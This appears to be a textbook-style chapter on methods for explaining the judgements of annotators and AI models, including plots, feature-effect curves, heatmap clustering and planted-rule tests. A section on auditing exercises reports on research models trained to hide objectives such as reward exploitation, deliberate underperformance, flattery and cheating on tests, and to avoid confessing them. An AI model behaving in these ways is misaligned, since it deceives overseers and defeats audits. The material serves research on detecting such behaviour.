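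It therefore makes sense to compare several methods, settings and random starts. Colouring the points by features as well as judgements helps explain the clusters, and colouring them by circumstances, such as the date of the judgement, can expose problems in how the data were collected.

### Plotting outputs and showing the inputs

In the plots so far, two inputs are close together if the analyst's features or embeddings for them are similar, but the interpreter may treat them quite differently. To place inputs by how similarly the interpreter treats them, we can apply dimensionality reduction to its outputs and show each input at the position of its output.

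Suppose an LLM grades essays on ten scales, from grammar to originality. PCA can reduce each essay's ten grades to a position on a plot. If we label each point with the essay's first line, we may find that essays that share only an opening quotation are close together. That would be a reason to test whether the LLM responds to quotations. A single yes/no judgement would give only two positions, so this method needs more detailed outputs, such as a classifier's probabilities for many classes.

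With internal access, one can plot activations instead. The lecture *Visualizations and Explanations* plots the activations entering an image classifier's last layer, coloured by the correct class. The plots of trained and untrained networks looked very different, but those of two trained networks, with accuracies of 92.6% and 94.4%, differed only slightly and in ways that were hard to interpret. Such a plot can show that a network has learned to separate the classes, but it is a weak tool for comparing two good networks.

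### Splitting the cases by judgement

The third route needs no coordinates. The analyst separates the cases by judgement and compares what is in each pile.

A random sample from each pile is the simplest start, but it can miss a lot. If 10% of the disliked images contain spiders, a sample of 20 has a 12% chance of containing none (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Blandfort and colleagues mention several other ways to choose examples, each of which helps with a different problem:

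- The case closest to the average of its pile gives an idea of what is ordinary.
- Cases chosen to be diverse show the range, as the prototypes and criticisms described earlier do.
- Anomalies can expose broken records, such as an empty post marked as aggressive.
- Cases with different scores, from clear likes to borderline ones, show what changes along the way.

As with prototypes, a feature that is common in one pile may be just as common in the other, so the analyst should look at both.

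The same applies to text. An ordinary summary of aggressive posts would describe their most common topics, which may be just as common in harmless posts, so a discriminative summary reports what differs between the two. Suppose "you" appears in 70% of the aggressive posts and 68% of the harmless ones, while "watch" appears in 12% and 2%. A list of frequent words would start with "you", but "watch" is more useful for telling the two piles apart. Other methods select whole sentences that are typical of one pile, or train a classifier to separate the piles and show the words it gives most weight.

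### Comparing collections of text with sparse autoencoders

Individual words cannot capture properties such as a hesitant tone. In 2025, interpretability researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for differences in such properties. HypotheSAEs, described earlier, trains an autoencoder on the embeddings of a particular collection, but the 2025 work reused one already trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used Llama only to process the texts, regardless of who wrote them.

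The researchers recorded which units each text activated and compared how often each unit was active in two collections. An LLM turned the largest differences into hypotheses, and an LLM judge checked how many texts in each collection had the proposed property. They used this method to compare several models' answers to 1,000 prompts, and found that Grok-4 was more likely than the other models to point out ambiguities in a question and that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to open with affirmations such as "Of course!". We could study an interpreter in the same way, by comparing the texts it accepts with those it rejects.

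For the three leading models, the confirmed differences averaged between 26 and 47 percentage points. The researchers counted any difference above one point as valid, which is too lenient because, with 1,000 answers per model, the standard error of a difference would be about two points for a property that half of the answers have, if the samples were independent. This objection does not apply to the large differences. The method used 3.5 million tokens for these comparisons, against 25.3 million for asking an LLM to compare the answers directly, and the recorded activations can be reused for further questions.

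The unit descriptions need checking against the texts. When the researchers rewrote texts in a more organised style, one of the three units that changed most had the description "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms". The unit probably responded to the letter Q in a question-and-answer layout.

Grouping texts by their active units also gave mixed results. Solutions to school maths problems fell into groups that differed in how the reasoning was written, while ordinary embeddings mostly grouped the problems by subject. But the groups of tweets did not match people's sentiment or emotion labels, even when the researchers kept only units related to those properties.

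### Curves for one feature

Instead of plotting the cases, we can plot how the judgement changes with one feature. A partial dependence plot sets the feature to the same value v in every case, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the judgements:

PD(v) = average over all cases i of f(v, other features of case i)

Repeating this for different values gives a curve. Since most of these altered cases are new, the analyst needs query access or a surrogate.

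Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves leave out the averaging and show one line per case. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced them because the average can hide interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Under the example rule, with all eight inputs weighted equally, the lines for explosions are:

| Other features | Judgement without explosions | Judgement with explosions | Effect |
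|---|---|---|---|
| neither nudity nor humour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| nudity only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| humour only | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| nudity and humour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| average (partial dependence) | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 |

Like the regression weight for explosions, the average suggests that they make every image slightly more likeable, which isn't true of any image.

Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data in which a feature raised the outcome in half of the cases and lowered it in the other half. The partial dependence curve was almost flat, while the ICE plot showed a cross of rising and falling lines. In a model of Boston house prices, the average effect of a neighbourhood's age was also nearly flat. They coloured the lines by number of rooms and found that predicted prices tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few. They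 started all the lines from the same point, which makes such differences easier to see.

With thousands of cases, the lines overlap too much to read. Even a readable plot does not show which other feature makes the lines differ, or, as *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) points out, whether the effects add or multiply. It can help to split the cases into regions where the lines are similar and plot each region separately. *GRANITE* (2026) did this for a model of bicycle rentals and found that all the curves were flat early in the morning on working days, which the averages over the whole dataset had hidden.

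Both kinds of curve set a feature to v in every case, which can create impossible combinations of values, as permutation importance does. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) describes accumulated local effects as a correction for correlated features. To study temperature, this method takes the days between 10 and 12 degrees, measures how the prediction changes on average when their temperature goes from 10 to 12, repeats this for the other intervals, and adds up the averages. Because each day's temperature changes only within its own interval, the method never has to predict rentals for a January day at 30 degrees.

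### Clustering heatmaps to find a shortcut

Each heatmap explains one judgement, and nobody can study thousands of them carefully. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups heatmaps by similarity.

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps so that small differences in position matter less.
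3. Link each heatmap to the most similar ones and divide the resulting network into groups with few links between them.
4. Look at the images and the average heatmap of each group, starting with groups that stand clearly apart.

They applied it to an older type of image classifier, trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The heatmaps for horses formed four groups. In one, they highlighted the horse and rider, and in another the hurdles and other surroundings of riding. In the other two, they highlighted a tag naming the source of the photograph, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. These two groups showed the same shortcut, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones, so there can be more groups than strategies.

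Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" answer, and adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the answer of a neural network trained on the same photographs. But SpRAy revealed that this network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding added at the edges to make the pictures square. People had missed this shortcut when they inspected the network's heatmaps by hand.

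Later versions group activity inside the network instead of heatmaps of the input, so the position of a tag matters less. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), a person still has to decide whether an unusual group reflects a shortcut or a valid strategy. The groups can also be poor. In a 2026 test of methods for correcting shortcuts, Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* used SpRAy to label which images contained the misleading feature. SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or when very few images broke the usual pattern, although those rare images are often the most informative.

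The edit remains the stronger evidence. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026) searches explanations of sound recordings for recurring concepts, but it likewise counts a shortcut as learned only if removing the accompanying sound makes the classifier significantly worse. This happened for four pairs of sounds, including birds with wind and cars with male speech.

### Testing what a plot suggests

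A plot can suggest a hypothesis, but the plotted cases cannot then confirm it, because the analyst chose the hypothesis to fit them. With many clusters, as with a long list of features, one may match the judgements by chance. If a plot shows 20 clusters of ten images and the user's judgements are made by coin toss, there is a 35% chance that at least one cluster has nine or more images with the same judgement.

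The analyst also can't usefully test whether the clusters differ in the features used to form them. If we split 100 values from a single bell curve at the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. This difference will be highly significant on a standard test, even though all the values came from one group.

The analyst can fix this by restating the pattern without reference to the plot and testing it on held-out cases. For example, "the island at the top left is mostly disliked" might become "the user dislikes screenshots with text". Restating the pattern is also necessary because standard t-SNE has no rule for adding new points to an existing plot. The analyst, or preferably someone who has not seen the judgements, then marks which held-out images contain text and compares the judgements of those with and without it. If the analyst can query the user,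 they can also remove the text from some screenshots and ask the user to judge them again.

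## Choosing between the methods and checking the answer

After spotting a pattern in a plot, an analyst still has to choose a method for testing it. No common score can rank the methods, because they are used to answer different questions and, as Blandfort and colleagues point out, their results differ too much in form. The table compares what each method needs and how it tends to go wrong, and the amounts of data it gives are approximate.

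| Method | Access | Question it answers | Result | Data or queries | Typical error | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correlation and regression | table | Which features go with the judgement? | coefficients | tens of cases per feature | an accompanying feature gets the credit | a weight jumps when another column enters |
| rule mining | table | Which combinations go with it? | if–then rules | hundreds of cases | chance patterns | shuffled judgements give equally good rules |
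| surrogate model | table | What would the interpreter say about a new case? | a stand-in model | hundreds to many thousands of cases | right answers for the wrong reasons | equally accurate surrogates disagree on new cases |
| heatmap | query or internal, or a surrogate | How does one score divide among the parts of an input? | a number for each part | one to thousands of runs per input | reading a share as the effect of a change | removing a highlighted part changes nothing |
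| prototype | table to select, internal or a surrogate to construct | What is typical of a judgement? | an example | dozens of cases, or many optimisation steps | an extreme case passes for a typical one | the opposite judgement has a similar prototype |
| ablation by refitting | table | Which features does prediction need? | a loss of accuracy | hundreds of cases | features that share information look useless | removing both costs far more than removing either |
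| ablation by editing | query | Does changing a feature change the judgement? | a change in judgement | two judgements per case, 100 or more cases | the edit changes something else too | an irrelevant edit has the same effect |
| visualisation | table | What might be worth testing? | a plot or a set of examples | dozens of cases or more | clusters that the method created | they vanish under another method or setting |

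### Six verdicts on nudity

In the running example, these methods give very different answers about nudity.

| Method | Verdict | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| correlation | 0 | all images with nudity and all images without it |
| regression weight | −0.5 | images with and without nudity, with humour and explosions held fixed |
| Shapley value, baseline 000 | −1/3 | image 5 and an image with none of the features |
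| Shapley value, baseline 010 | −1/2 | image 5 and an image with only humour |
| loss from refitting | 1/6 | the best possible accuracy with and without the nudity column |
| editing image 5 | "dislike" becomes "like" | image 5 and the same image without nudity |

All six are correct because each makes a different comparison. The loss from refitting has no sign because it only counts the images that a surrogate must get wrong without the column.

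The verdicts conflict only if we overinterpret them. Nudity and likes are uncorrelated in these six images, but the edit shows that the user doesn't ignore nudity. In line with the impossibility theorem for heatmaps, we can't tell from either Shapley value what removing the nudity would do.

They also differ in how much they assume. Across the four functions that fit the table, the Shapley value for the baseline 000 ranges from −1/3 to +1/6, so even its sign is uncertain. The value of −1/2 and the result of the edit use only images that the user has judged, so they are safer to report.

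### Reliable, understandable, and covering the variation

Blandfort and colleagues propose that a good result should be reliable, be simple to understand, and cover as much of the variation in the judgements as possible. Reliability includes statistical significance and robustness. Statisticians insist on reliability and often report coverage as R², but it isn't clear how to measure coverage for heatmaps and prototypes.

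The criteria can conflict even with six images. The rule "like if there is no humour" is easy to understand and gets five images right. The example rule gets all six right, but it needs two more conditions just to fit image 2. If the user reverses 10% of judgements at random, there is a 47% chance of at least one slip in six judgements (1 − 0.9⁶), so the extra conditions might describe a slip, which would make the rule with better coverage less reliable. Averaging importance scores over many refitted models, as described earlier, improves reliability but leaves no single model that a reader could follow.

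It makes sense to treat reliability as a requirement and trade off only simplicity and coverage, because simplicity doesn't make an unreliable finding more useful. How much coverage to give up depends on the purpose. A company that wants to predict an annotator's labels can use a neural network, but a supervisor who wants to discuss them with the annotator needs a few plain sentences.

### Planting a rule

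A result can meet all three criteria and still be wrong about the interpreter, as with the surrogate that detects smoke instead of explosions. The strongest general check is to try the method on an interpreter whose rule we already know.

1. Plant a rule, for example by training an image classifier to answer "cicada" when a photograph contains a fork.
2. Confirm that the behaviour appears with the trigger and not without it.
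3. Prepare similar interpreters without the planted rule.
4. Give both kinds to an analyst who knows neither the rule nor which interpreters have one.
5. Count the hits (planted rules the analyst found) and the false alarms (reported rules that nobody planted).

A method's false alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate. Suppose a method detects 75% of the features that an interpreter relies on and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. If the interpreter relies on 100 out of 1,000 features, the method will flag 75 features correctly and 135 wrongly, so only 36% of the flagged features will be ones the interpreter relies on.

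The analyst also has to decide in advance what counts as a hit. Karagoz and colleagues list several ways to check a heatmap against a planted patch, such as whether the highest attribution lies inside the patch and what share of the total attribution falls there. A heatmap can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

### Planted shortcuts in image classifiers

Explanation methods did poorly in early tests of this kind. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers of X-rays and dog photographs to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as relying on one of these signals if adding it moved more than 85% of other images into the target class, and as sound if adding it moved fewer than 10%.

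Heatmaps highlighted the tag in tagged images even for classifiers that ignored it, so anyone looking at them would have wrongly concluded that those classifiers relied on the tag. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the heatmaps' similarity to the correct one (where 1 means identical) was 0.71 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.76 for those that ignored it.

The researchers also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who were not warned about possible shortcuts gave the faulty classifiers a median of 4 if they saw only predictions and 3 if they also saw any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifiers. One kind also lowered the median for sound classifiers to 3. The median for faulty classifiers fell to 2 only among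 people who knew which shortcuts to look for and saw scores for named concepts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers, including the fork, and tested nine ways of constructing images to reveal them. A thousand people saw images from one method or from all nine, and picked each trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people who saw images from the best single method were right less than 50% of the time. People who saw images from all nine methods did best, though not by a significant margin. However, the four triggers that were ordinary objects worked on only 31–43% of images, so weak planting may explain some of the failures. Casper and colleagues also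 tried 16 heatmap methods on images that contained a trigger, and most did little better than a simple edge detector, if at all.

### Hidden rules in language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) set a task much like the running example. They trained 720 small language models to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following hidden decision trees that each used one to four of ten fields. Some models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and others learned to give misleading explanations. An LLM analyst saw ten random cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and then predicted the model's decisions on other cases. The table shows the percentage of its predictions that were right, along with the results of two simple methods that don't use an LLM.

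| Basis for the prediction | No explanations trained | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| examples and the model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| examples and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| examples and relevance patching, another attribution method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| examples and a sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
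| copying the most similar example | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| a vote among decision trees that fit the examples | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were truthful, but did slightly worse than the examples alone when they were misleading. In a real audit, the analyst wouldn't know which was the case. Attributions helped a little in all three conditions, and helped more with naming the relevant fields. Without trained explanations, relevance patching raised the F1 score for naming fields (which penalises both missed and wrongly named fields) from 62% to 78%.

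The vote among trees needs no access to the model's internals, yet it did almost as well as relevance patching when explanations were misleading. It benefits from correctly assuming that the rule is a tree, so knowing the form of a rule can help about as much as looking inside the model. The analyst had to work with random cases. An obvious alternative was to change one field at a time, but Zhong and colleagues leave the choice of cases to future work.

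### Auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, investigators look for a planted behaviour without knowing what kind it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two exercises from 2025. In one, three of four human teams discovered that a language model had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward system. In the other, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

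A human team can't repeat an exercise once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They trained 56 models to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which gave the trained model many unfinished texts and collected its continuations, raised this to 58.0%.

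Tools that use the model's internals helped the investigator with some models, but on average they made it less successful with those trained most strongly not to confess. The investigator also failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to programming contests, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

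These success rates come from lenient scoring. The investigator could name ten possible behaviours, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. Wrong guesses carried no penalty and every model had a planted behaviour, so the rates measure hits but not false alarms.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects the result. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They adjusted the training to make each habit about equally strong in all versions. The tools' success still varied widely between versions, and the differences between training methods mostly did not carry over from one habit or tool to another. A tool that passes a test on models trained in one way may therefore fail on models trained in another.

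Planting a behaviour can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that their conversation scores had fallen to 86% of the original model's. Retraining the models by a different method restored much of the lost ability. Results from the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate predictions, improved more in models whose general abilities recovered more. The *Pando* results may therefore understate how well this tool works. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a planted model keeps its general abilities and natural style, as well as testing the behaviour with and without the trigger.

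### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers can avoid these problems by studying natural behaviour, as long as an experiment can establish its cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected answers to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find what caused those answers. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

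An LLM then predicted whether particular edits would change a behaviour. It was given the transcript, either alone or with the output of one of three tools for reading activations. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature and the behaviour but hardly ever linked them. One tool's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

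The study excluded tools that change activations because using them would come close to running the experiment itself. It also covered only behaviours that a prompt edit can explain. But for those behaviours, an analyst who can edit the prompt should try that before looking inside the model.

### Whether explanations help people

A correct explanation is of little use if readers draw the wrong conclusions from it. Researchers test for this by asking people to predict the interpreter's judgements. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where people predict the judgement of an input, from counterfactual simulation, where they predict how a change to the input would affect the judgement. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people instead have to find a change that would alter the judgement.

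An explanation should be scored by how much better people predict the judgements with it than without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that a gain near zero may only mean that the judgements were already easy to predict, while a negative gain means that the explanation misled people.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how correct a heatmap has to be. In the study, 200 people predicted a simulated AI's classifications of line graphs, a task in which prior knowledge was no help. Depending on the group, the highlighted region overlapped the region the AI used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants had 20 practice trials with feedback and then 20 test trials. Those with 70% or 55% overlap predicted less accurately than those with fully correct heatmaps, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

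Even with fully correct heatmaps, only some participants did well, and some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Participants' own ratings were related to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. Asking readers whether they found the explanation helpful is therefore not enough, and it is worth also asking them to predict new judgements and to name the features behind them.

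### A human annotator with 500 labelled posts

Suppose an annotator has marked 110 of 500 posts as aggressive. With table access, the analyst could proceed as follows.

1. Put 150 posts aside. Have someone who can't see the judgements code about 15 features in all 500 posts, such as insults, threats and capital letters.
2. Read 20 aggressive and 20 harmless posts from the other 350, then compare the rate of aggressive judgements with and without each feature. More complicated methods need to improve on this.
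3. Fit a penalised regression and a short decision tree. Also train a model on embeddings, and look for missing features if it predicts much better.
4. Run a planted test. Replace the judgements of the 350 posts with those of an invented rule, such as "aggressive if there is a threat", and reverse 10% of them at random. A colleague who doesn't know the rule repeats the analysis. Do this with several rules, and with shuffled judgements that follow no rule.
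5. Write down at most five claims, including the direction of each effect. Test them once on the 150 posts, using the Holm procedure.

The planted test shows what this amount of data can reveal. If the colleague misses most of the rules, or finds rules in the shuffled judgements, the analyst should reduce the number of features before going further.

The final test can confirm only large effects of fairly common features. Suppose 30 held-out posts contain insults and 120 do not, and the annotator marked 15 of the first group (50%) and 18 of the second (15%) as aggressive. The difference is 35 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 54. If only six posts contained insults, the same difference would have an interval of roughly −5 to 75. That interval includes zero, so the test would neither confirm nor rule out an effect.

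A claim is weakened if it fails on the held-out posts, or if the feature's weight disappears when a related feature, such as threats, enters the regression. If the annotator is still available, a stronger test is to remove the insults from 40 posts and ask the annotator to judge both versions afresh, well apart and in random order. The 40 posts should include some that the annotator originally marked as harmless. If all of them had been marked as aggressive, random slips could only change the labels to harmless, which would look like an effect of removing the insults.

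The analyst can stop when the readable model predicts about as well as the annotator's consistency allows, or when the remaining ideas concern features too rare to test. The analyst could report a finding like this: "In 150 held-out posts, the annotator marked 50% of posts with insults as aggressive, and 15% of posts without them. We have not tested whether removing an insult changes the judgement."

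### A language-model judge that answers any query

Suppose an LLM compares pairs of answers and picks the better one. With unlimited queries, experiments should come first.

1. Fix the model version, prompt and settings. Show 100 pairs in both orders and with small changes to the wording of the prompt, to see how often the verdict changes for no good reason.
2. Read 50 verdicts and ask the judge what it looks for. Treat its replies only as ideas to test, since judges have followed labels that they never mentioned.
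3. For each idea, edit one answer in 100 pairs and compare the verdicts before and after. Include irrelevant edits of similar size.
4. Test the strongest three features in all eight combinations, in case they replace or cancel each other.
5. Repeat the most important edits on new pairs, then check whether the findings predict the judge's verdicts on ordinary, unedited pairs.

Karvonen and colleagues' investigations are a useful model for the third step. Each investigation cost about $1–2 and covered 5 to 15 kinds of edit, usually with 30 responses per version. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 points and as ineffective if it changed it by at most 15. Someone evaluating a judge will usually care about smaller shifts, so testing many pairs is better than repeating a few many times.

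A planted test is easy here too. A colleague adds a secret instruction to the judge's prompt, such as "prefer the answer with more numbers", and the analyst tries to discover it. Some rounds should have no secret instruction. The colleague also needs to check that the judge follows the instruction only where it applies. When Szablewski and colleagues used prompts to give models a habit, some of the models showed it in up to 12.5% of unrelated cases.

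It helps to decide in advance how small a shift would be unimportant and how many pairs to test. Suppose shifts below five points don't matter, and turning an answer into a list makes the judge switch to it in 15% of 400 pairs and away from it in 5%. The net shift is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14, so the effect is large enough to matter and the analyst can stop. An interval entirely between −5 and 5 would show that the shift is too small to matter. If the interval includes 5 or −5, the result is undecided. Adding pairs until the result becomes significant would produce false alarms.

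An effect is doubtful if irrelevant edits shift the verdicts by a similar amount, or if it appears with only one wording of the prompt. If the effect changes direction between topics, the analyst should report the topics separately. The final claim might read "With this prompt and model version, presenting the same content as a list raised an answer's win rate by 10 points (95% interval 6 to 14, 400 pairs of everyday questions)." For a feature with no visible effect, "the average shift was smaller than five points" is better than "the judge ignores it", because opposite effects may have cancelled out.
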